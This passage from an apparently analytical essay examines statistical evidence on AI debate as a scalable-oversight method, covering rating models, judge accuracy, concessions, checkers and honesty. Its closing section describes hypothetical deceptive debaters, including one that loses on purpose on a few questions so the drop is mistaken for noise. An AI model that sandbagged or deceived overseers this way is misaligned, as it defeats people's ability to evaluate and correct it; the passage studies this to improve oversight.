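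If the correct side wins three-quarters of the debates, the standard error on those five datasets is about 77 points on the usual Elo scale for each debater's advantage and about 116 for the difference between two debaters' advantages. On the three hidden-article datasets, the standard errors are about 99 and 150. A 100-point difference in advantage between the strongest and weakest debaters, which would move judge accuracy from about 70% to 80%, could therefore easily go undetected. The slight upward trend on the hidden-article tasks could be due to chance.

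The judge accuracy results are better evidence, because each self-play accuracy comes directly from a large set of debates and doesn't depend on how well the ratings fit. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each dataset. On 640 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a ten-point gain should have been visible. Any benefit from stronger debaters on these tasks is probably modest.

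The small 2024 replication on school maths problems found no positive relation between a debater's rating and judge accuracy, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' results. But with 100 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the difference between two debaters has a standard error of about six. The replication is therefore evidence against a large effect on maths problems but gives little evidence about a small one.

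### Debaters trained to win

Comparing Arnesen and colleagues' training checkpoints is a more direct test than best-of-N. In self-play, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the initial one. The debater was not trained to make the judge accurate, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, was not trained on transcripts from these debaters.

We can use the two-rating model to compare the gain in accuracy with the gain in skill. Accuracy averaged 77% over all the checkpoints, so we'll suppose it rose from 75% to 79%, which would increase the correct-answer advantage by about 39 points, from 191 to 230. Over the same training, the debater's Elo rating rose by about 262 points. If we treat that as the rise in skill, the correct rating rose by about 280 points and the incorrect rating by about 240. The calculation is rough because the ratings come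 from pairs of debates, but it suggests that training also made the model much better at defending wrong answers.

Accuracy increased with skill both on questions the initial model got right and on those it got wrong. This is much more encouraging than gains on the easy questions alone, because debate is meant to help with questions that are hard for the models too. The debaters' win rates also correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, so they hadn't merely learned to exploit one judge's quirks.

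In consultancy, by comparison, the fully trained consultant persuaded the judge only about half the time, up from 36%, so the arithmetic limit on accuracy didn't apply. Judge accuracy still showed no upward trend as the consultants improved.

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for the four-point gain. Yet two accuracies of 75% and 79%, each from 433 independent debates, would differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The test therefore probably uses more information than these two accuracies, such as results from all the checkpoints or question-by-question comparisons. Such a test can show that accuracy improved during this training run, but not how much it would improve in another run, with a larger model, or with much longer training.

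### How much the plots can show

The 20 debaters in the plot of judge accuracy against rating came from only four base models, so the points are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be, even if they lie close to a line. Khan and colleagues found that the base model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else. GPT-4-Turbo, for instance, used fewer invented quotations than the others. A model that quotes accurately may win more debates and also help judges find the truth, which would produce a correlation even if optimising any one model for persuasiveness did not improve judge accuracy.

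The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level depends heavily on the number of independent points. It is 0.44 with 20 points, 0.88 with five, and 0.95 with four. Khan and colleagues' plot has somewhere between four and 20 independent points, because versions of one model differ from each other but mostly behave alike.

A simple check is to fit a separate intercept for each base model, so that the slope depends only on comparisons between versions of the same model. Khan and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy comes close to this, because it includes only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy still rises with persuasiveness. But Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship ambiguous among the stronger, GPT-4-level debaters. That is roughly what we would expect if best-of-N stops raising persuasiveness at about N = 8, since the ratings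 would then differ too little to show a clear trend in accuracy.

Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids confounding from differences between base models, but successive checkpoints come from the same training run, so any chance event in that run affects all the later ones. Repeating the training from different random seeds would show whether a result depends on such an event.

The debaters' ratings come from matches with each other, so their errors are correlated. If one debater gets a lucky set of questions, its rating goes up and so do the ratings of debaters that did well against it. A Swiss tournament mostly pairs debaters of similar strength, so neighbouring points on the plot tend to shift together. The points can then lie closer to a smooth curve than independent measurements would.

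Errors in the estimated advantages, by contrast, add scatter rather than a false trend. Each match measures the sum of two debaters' advantages, so an overestimate of one tends to come with an underestimate of the other.

A plot of advantage against rating may also be flawed because both numbers come from the same debates. An error that raises C_i raises both the debater's skill and its advantage, while an error that raises I_i raises its skill and lowers its advantage. If the two errors are about equally large, their effects cancel. A very strong debater wins nearly all its debates for the correct answer, so its correct rating is the less certain of the two, and errors will tend to move its point up and to the right. For a very weak debater, the incorrect rating is less certain, and errors tend to move its point down and to the right. Neither effect looks large enough to create the trend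 in Khan and colleagues' data, but using separate questions for cross-play and self-play, as they did for accuracy, avoids the problem.

**Errors on both axes.** An ordinary regression assumes that the horizontal variable has no error. If the ratings are noisy, the fitted slope is too shallow by a factor of

(variance of the true ratings) / (variance of the true ratings + variance of their errors)

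For a tournament like Khan and colleagues', where ratings vary by about 100 points and have errors of about 20, the factor is 0.96 and we can ignore it. For Kenton and colleagues' tasks without an article, each rating has a standard error of about 25 points relative to the average debater. If the true ratings also vary by about 25 points, the estimated slope is half its real value. Noise therefore explains some of the weak relationship there, but not why the accuracies themselves were so similar.

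The bootstrap can account for the sampling errors if each repetition redraws the cross-play and self-play questions, refits all the ratings, recomputes the accuracies and fits the line again. The spread of the resulting slopes gives an interval that reflects the shared opponents and the errors on both axes. The bootstrap can't make up for having few base models, so it helps to repeat the fit with each model family left out in turn. If the slope depends on the five GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters at the bottom, for example, the plot provides little evidence about what happens when a strong debater gets stronger.

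### Extending the ratings to stronger systems

These plots compare debaters of equal strength, since judge accuracy comes from self-play. Supervision may instead involve a weaker honest model arguing against a stronger dishonest one. Under the two-rating model, the honest side wins more than half of these debates only if its correct rating exceeds the other model's incorrect rating. If each model's correct rating were 200 points above its incorrect rating, that advantage would offset a skill gap of up to 200 points. With a gap of 400 points, the honest side would win 24% of the debates.

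*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game, such as debate, between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It gives models ratings specific to each game and fits curves that relate those ratings to general ability. The curves are straight lines that go flat at both ends, because a model can be too weak to play the game at all or so strong that extra ability no longer helps. The paper also considers chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

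At a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, such oversight succeeds an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate. If the overseer had no advantage, a 400-point gap in the game itself would give it about a 9% chance of winning. The estimate implies that general ability translates only partly into skill at debate, that the overseer has a substantial advantage, or that the chain makes up some of the difference. The estimated success rate falls as the supervised systems get stronger. The estimate assumes that the fitted curves hold for untested models, and they would not hold if a debater's rating for arguing the incorrect answer started to catch up with its rating for arguing the correct one.

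## What the gap between correct and incorrect play measures

Researchers usually read a positive correct-answer advantage as a sign that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues make a strong case for this. Naive model judges did no better than guessing on the study's questions, so they could not have known the answers in advance. In self-play, the two debaters differed only in the answer they defended, yet the correct side won 76% of the time.

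Debaters with the correct answer plausibly have an advantage because they can usually find more support in the story and can put misleading quotations back in context. This advantage grew as best-of-N selection made debaters more persuasive, even though the selection used no answer key and would have chosen a convincing lie just as readily.

The gap between correct and incorrect play includes the effect of anything that helps the side with the correct answer. The judge may already know the answer, or the debater on the wrong side may give up. The wrong answer may be weak, and a model may argue better for the answer it would have given itself. The size of each effect matters because not all of them will carry over to harder questions or less honest models.

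### What the judge already knows

If a judge ignores what the debaters write, the Elo gap between correct and incorrect play depends only on the judge's accuracy without a debate. The correct side's advantage is 241 points if that accuracy is 80%, and 70 points if it is 60%.

The obvious correction is to subtract the naive judge's figure:

what the debate adds = log-odds after the debate − log-odds before it

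Khan and colleagues' model judges were 48% accurate before the debate (−14 Elo points) and 75.6% accurate after it (196 points), so the debate added 210 points. Human judges went from 60% (70 points) to 88% (346 points), a gain of 276. Subtracting the pre-debate rating gap hardly changes the overall result on these questions.

Subtracting the Elo gap without a debate from the gap with one assumes that the judge keeps its earlier opinion and adds the evidence from the debate to it, with the same effect on every question. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 60% of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, which makes it 80% accurate. If debates raise its accuracy to 75% on the questions where it would have guessed, it gets 90% overall. Subtraction gives a gain of 141 points, but the debates added 191 points on the questions where the judge would have guessed.

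The correction also fails if the judge sets aside its own knowledge when it reads a debate. Kenton and colleagues found that, on tasks without a hidden article, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after reading a debate than when it answered directly, so subtracting its direct accuracy from its accuracy after debate gives a negative number. Yet in the ratings based on the same judge's verdicts, the truth looked especially easy to defend on those tasks. That advantage could therefore come entirely from the judge's own knowledge. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 gained a little accuracy from debates, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B lost accuracy.

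A better approach is to measure the judge's opinion on each question and let the fit decide how much it counts:

log-odds that the correct side wins on question q = C_i − I_j + γ × L_q

Here L_q is the judge's log-odds for the correct answer before the debate, and C_i − I_j is the difference between the two sides' ratings. If γ is 1, this is the same as subtracting L_q question by question, and if γ is 0, the judge ignores its earlier opinion. In this model, C_i − I_i estimates debater i's advantage on a question where the judge has no opinion. Because model judges are often overconfident, it may be safer to ask the naive judge each question many times, in both answer orders, and compute L_q from the share of correct answers. This takes far less compute than the debates.

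Restricting the analysis to questions that the naive judge gets wrong is a poor substitute, because the judge starts out favoring the wrong answer, which makes the debaters' contribution look smaller than it is.

### A truth advantage that depends on the listener

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the listener's knowledge matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser who was told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. This was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

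The experimenters also varied how often the model adviser had been right in earlier conversations. To keep its reputation from biasing the comparison, they pooled only first conversations and those final conversations in which the truth of the adviser's answer didn't depend on its record. When participants initially disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false, a gap of about 96 Elo points.

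The gap depended almost entirely on participants' confidence in their own answer. The fitted difference between true and false was about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the change came from people who had started with the correct answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's predicted success against them fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% against people who had started with the wrong answer.

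A true answer wasn't much easier to argue for than a false one, but it was harder to persuade someone of a false answer if they already knew it was wrong. In the first experiment, the final conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the model did slightly better arguing for false answers (82%) than for true ones (76%), a difference well within chance.

Knowledge wasn't enough without a conversation, though. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among participants who disagreed with the answer and got no feedback on whether they had been right, true hints persuaded 25% and false hints 32%. Conversations persuaded 81% when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. Explaining a false answer apparently gave people something to object to.

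These results seem to conflict with Khan and colleagues' study, where the judges knew almost nothing and the correct side still had a large advantage. The most likely reason is that Jones and colleagues' participants heard only one side and had no verified quotations, as in consultancy without a source text. If so, the correct side's advantage with uninformed judges depends on having an opponent, checkable evidence or both. Jones and colleagues suggest running the debate set-up on their kind of question, which would test this.

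### When the wrong side gives up

Concessions by models trained to be honest also widen the gap. If the debater on the wrong side concedes in a share c of debates, and the judge is otherwise right with probability p, judge accuracy becomes

c + (1 − c) × p

This assumes that the judge always believes a concession. The table converts the result into a correct-answer advantage in Elo points.

| Wrong side concedes in | Judge otherwise right 50% | Judge otherwise right 70% | Judge otherwise right 90% |
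|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of debates | 0 | 147 | 382 |
| 5% | 17 | 160 | 392 |
| 10% | 35 | 173 | 402 |
| 20% | 70 | 200 | 424 |

The arguments in the first column contain no useful information, yet truth appears to have a 70-point advantage because the debater gives up in a fifth of the debates where it argues the wrong side.

Khan and colleagues chose prompts by rating because conceding lowers a debater's rating but raises judge accuracy. Suppose two debaters in the 70% column are equally good, but only one concedes, on 10% of the questions where it has the wrong answer. Its aggregate rating falls 10 points below its opponent's, but its judge accuracy in self-play rises from 70% to 73%.

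Separate ratings for correct and incorrect play show which one changed the gap. The concessions lower the debater's incorrect rating by 26 points and leave its correct rating unchanged. A gap that widens because the incorrect rating fell is much less encouraging than one that widens because the correct rating rose.

Concessions are unlikely to explain why the correct side's advantage grew in Khan and colleagues' tournament. A preference model scores concessions low, so best-of-N should remove them as N grows, and the advantage should have shrunk if they were its main source. In consultancy, incorrect consultants did gain more from selection than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve their deception. The same effect probably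 occurs in debate, where something else outweighs it.

Jones and colleagues counted how often model advisers conceded their assigned answer, which happened in 8.0% of conversations when the answer was false and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Models that didn't concede persuaded 71% of the participants who initially disagreed, while models that conceded persuaded 8%. Only 12 of the 677 conversations in the pooled comparison of true and false answers contained a concession, but excluding them reduced the gap from about 96 Elo points to about 75.

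It is debatable whether to exclude conversations in which the model conceded. Nearly half of all concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the adviser had to claim that it reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 instead of day 9. Models conceded in 54% of those conversations, while 11 of the 30 questions produced no concessions. Models seem to have conceded on the sourdough question less out of a habit of honesty than because simple arithmetic disproves the claim, which is what "truth is easier to defend" is supposed to mean. Excluding such conversations also tends to exclude the participants who argued back best. Jones and colleagues treat the figure without concessions as a lower bound, and it makes sense to publish it alongside the figure that includes them.

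Counting explicit concessions also misses half-hearted arguments. Jones and colleagues found that it caught only 30% of the cases in which model advisers failed to argue for their assigned answer at all.

The most direct way to test how much of a measured gap depends on concessions is to repeat the tournament with debaters that don't concede. A small 2024 project found that GPT-4, when defending wrong answers to algebra questions, regularly revealed that they were wrong, even when instructed to stick to them. This nearly stopped when the prompts asked it first to describe a mistake that would lead to the wrong answer, and then to write out the faulty solution as a confident student would. Prompting this way requires telling the model that its answer is wrong, so it is suitable for this test but not for real oversight.

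### Checkable evidence and the choice of wrong answer

Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to debates in which debaters can offer verified evidence. Their judge relied heavily on the verification marks, so part of the measured advantage comes from the quotation checker. Removing the marks from finished transcripts and judging them again would give an estimate of this part without new debates. Rerunning the debates without the checker as well would be better, because debaters would probably invent more quotations if nothing exposed them.

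More checking doesn't always help the correct side. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three invented continents three times. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge couldn't see it, but could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a claim. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the wrong side won, with the correct side's advantage in Elo points in brackets.

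| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (685) | 18.6% (256) |
| 1 | 8.8% (406) | 21.4% (226) |
| 2 | 9.4% (394) | 26.1% (181) |
| 5 | 5.3% (501) | 23.0% (210) |

With 20 questions, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to rule out a 5% error rate. The figure of 685 is also rough, since it is based on six debates.

When a judge was right without checks but wrong with them, the transcripts showed two kinds of mistake. The 70B judge mostly checked a true or nearly true claim from the honest side, and the checking model wrongly rejected it. For example, one description said that a state had paid a penalty but not whether anyone disputed it. When the judge asked if the state had paid "without dispute", the checking model answered no. The 8B judge mostly confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and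 took this as a reason to believe the rest of what that side wrote.

One question of this kind cut the correct side's advantage with the 70B judge by almost 300 points, although the debates hadn't changed. A gap measured with a reliable quotation checker might therefore be quite different with a fallible one.

The judge may have reached 98% accuracy without any checks partly because the answers alone gave away the truth. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions and both answers, and there was no naive judge to test this. The debaters may also have helped by conceding facts. In one published round, about whether a blockade had strengthened a trading power, the dishonest side accepted its opponent's central fact, that iron production had overtaken bronze, and argued only that it was misleading. When both sides agree on a fact, a judge that can't read the description can safely believe it.

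The wrong answer affects the gap as much as the evidence does. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and the correct side wins 70% of debates against the most tempting one and 90% against each of the others. If the incorrect side argues for the most tempting option, as in Khan and colleagues' design, the gap is 147 Elo points. If the same debaters compete but the wrong option is chosen at random, as in Kenton and colleagues' design, the correct side wins 83% on average and the gap is 280 points.

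The correct side's advantage can't be compared directly between studies that use different rules to pick the wrong answer. An experimenter can measure the effect by running the same match with wrong answers picked under each rule. The naive judge has to see the same pair of answers as the judge of the debate, since a silly option is easy to reject without reading the arguments.

### Correct answers and honest answers

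A debater assigned the correct answer isn't necessarily being honest, because the model might have chosen the other answer if asked directly. In a variant that Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer that the same model gives when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. On the remaining 12%, 16% and 29%, the debater with the correct answer was arguing against the model's own view.

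In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the correct side had an advantage of 269 points where the initial model preferred the correct answer and 113 where it didn't. Suppose that being correct is worth t points and defending the answer the model prefers is worth h. Then t + h = 269 and t − h = 113, so t is 191 and h is 78. These are rough estimates, and h is probably too high, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder in other ways, for example because the story contains a misleading passage.

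If h were also 78 on Kenton and colleagues' tasks, it would add about 59 points to the average advantage on the hidden-article questions (88% minus 12%, times 78) and about 33 on the image questions. It would add nothing to the average on questions so hard that the model is right only half the time. If a model had learned a common misconception, h would add points to the wrong side. The t of 191 is more reassuring, because it means the correct side usually won even when the debaters' own model had preferred the other answer.

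Similarly, when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much better at rejecting it in open debate than in consultancy, where nobody argued the other side.

### Rating debaters by what they believe

Carro and colleagues tried to measure the effect of belief using questions with no correct answer. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. They asked each of the four debater models every question five times and took its most common response as its prior stance. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's stance was inconsistent, which left 145.

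The four models debated these questions in the round-robin described earlier, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In simultaneous debates, the overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings for defending its prior stance and for arguing against it, in the same way as for correct and incorrect answers. All four models had higher ratings when defending their prior stance.

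In debates where the models took turns, the gap was fairly small for both o3, the top-rated model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest, so it didn't simply shrink as debaters got better. Claude Sonnet 4 was rated almost level with o3 when both defended their prior stances. Its lower overall rating came mainly from debates where it had to argue against its own stance.

The judge's own opinion could produce this result even if models argue no better for what they believe. In simultaneous debates, the judge made 24 decisions on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same stance, whichever model was defending it. A judge deciding at random would have averaged about 58%. A steady 84.5% preference corresponds to a gap of nearly 300 Elo points, more than the 199 points between the best and worst debaters.

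The judge is also a chatbot, and on a question such as whether an official should take a bribe, it probably agrees with all four debaters. A model defending its prior stance would then usually be defending the judge's opinion too. Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a substantial influence and propose measuring them in future work. The useful comparison would be on questions where the judge and the debater disagree beforehand.

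Another result from Carro and colleagues fits this explanation. They had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's prior stance and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those arguments were better and still lost, the verdicts depended on something other than argument quality. They suggest instead that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

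The prompts told debaters to convince a judge with a particular personality, chosen to disagree with the model's prior stance. The actual judge had no such personality, so some arguments may have appealed to opinions it didn't hold.

### Honest and dishonest people

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment separates honesty from correctness better than the model experiments do, because human persuaders had answered each question before they were randomly assigned a side. In the 123 final conversations, they did about equally well when arguing for their own initial answer (50%) and against it (48%). The two cases looked very different once the truth of the assigned answer was taken into account:

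| Assigned answer | Persuader's own initial answer | Not the persuader's initial answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

The gap between true and false answers was about 91 Elo points when people defended their own answer and about 363 when they argued against it. They did worst with answers they had correctly judged false, which supports the idea that lying is hard. But they did best with true answers they had initially judged false, which isn't what we would expect if people simply argue better for what they believe.

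With about 30 conversations in each cell, each percentage has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points, so this is weak evidence either way. The results for model advisers can't settle the question, because the true answer was usually also the one the model would have given if asked. In the same experiment, GPT-5 convinced 78% of participants when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, while human persuaders convinced 65% and 33%. The gap was about 127 Elo points for GPT-5 and 231 for people, but the difference between these gaps wasn't statistically significant.

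### Models trained to deceive

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both warn that training models to be honest may have made debaters less effective when arguing for incorrect answers. Kenton et al. would like to repeat their study with models trained only to be helpful.

A model trained to deceive would presumably have a higher incorrect rating. If its correct rating stayed the same, a rise of 196 points would erase the advantage that Khan and colleagues measured. Judging by the estimates above, removing concessions would reduce that advantage by a few tens of points, and removing the benefit of defending the model's own answer would reduce it by perhaps 60 more. The correct side would still have an advantage, but these estimates come from models that had little practice at lying, and a model with more practice might find tactics that none of them used.

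The closest evidence comes from models that had a reason to deceive. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their model for winning from either side, and by the rough calculation in the previous section, this training raised its correct rating slightly more than its incorrect one. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 had explicit permission to make false claims. It never conceded in 702 conversations, and it made misleading statements in 84% of its conversations on the false side, versus 66% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 still did better with true answers, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Neither Arnesen and colleagues' model nor GPT-5 had a goal of its own that deception would serve.

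A model with such a goal might lie only when it mattered, which would barely change its average advantage. Suppose two copies of a model normally lead the judge to the correct answer 75.6% of the time, but the copy arguing for the correct answer loses on purpose on 5% of questions. Judge accuracy falls to 71.8% and the advantage to about 162 points. With 400 questions per measurement, that drop is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference between two runs, so it would usually be mistaken for noise.

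A small gap among honest models is more informative than a large one. If the correct side has no advantage even when its opponent tends to concede, there's little reason to expect one against a debater determined to deceive. A large gap shows that the judge can find the truth when debaters are cooperative, but it probably overestimates the correct side's advantage against deceptive ones. A better estimate would come from fine-tuning a copy of a debater to defend false answers without conceding, and entering it in the same tournament as the original. If the copy's incorrect rating rose much more than its correct rating, that would show that much of the original gap came from honesty training.
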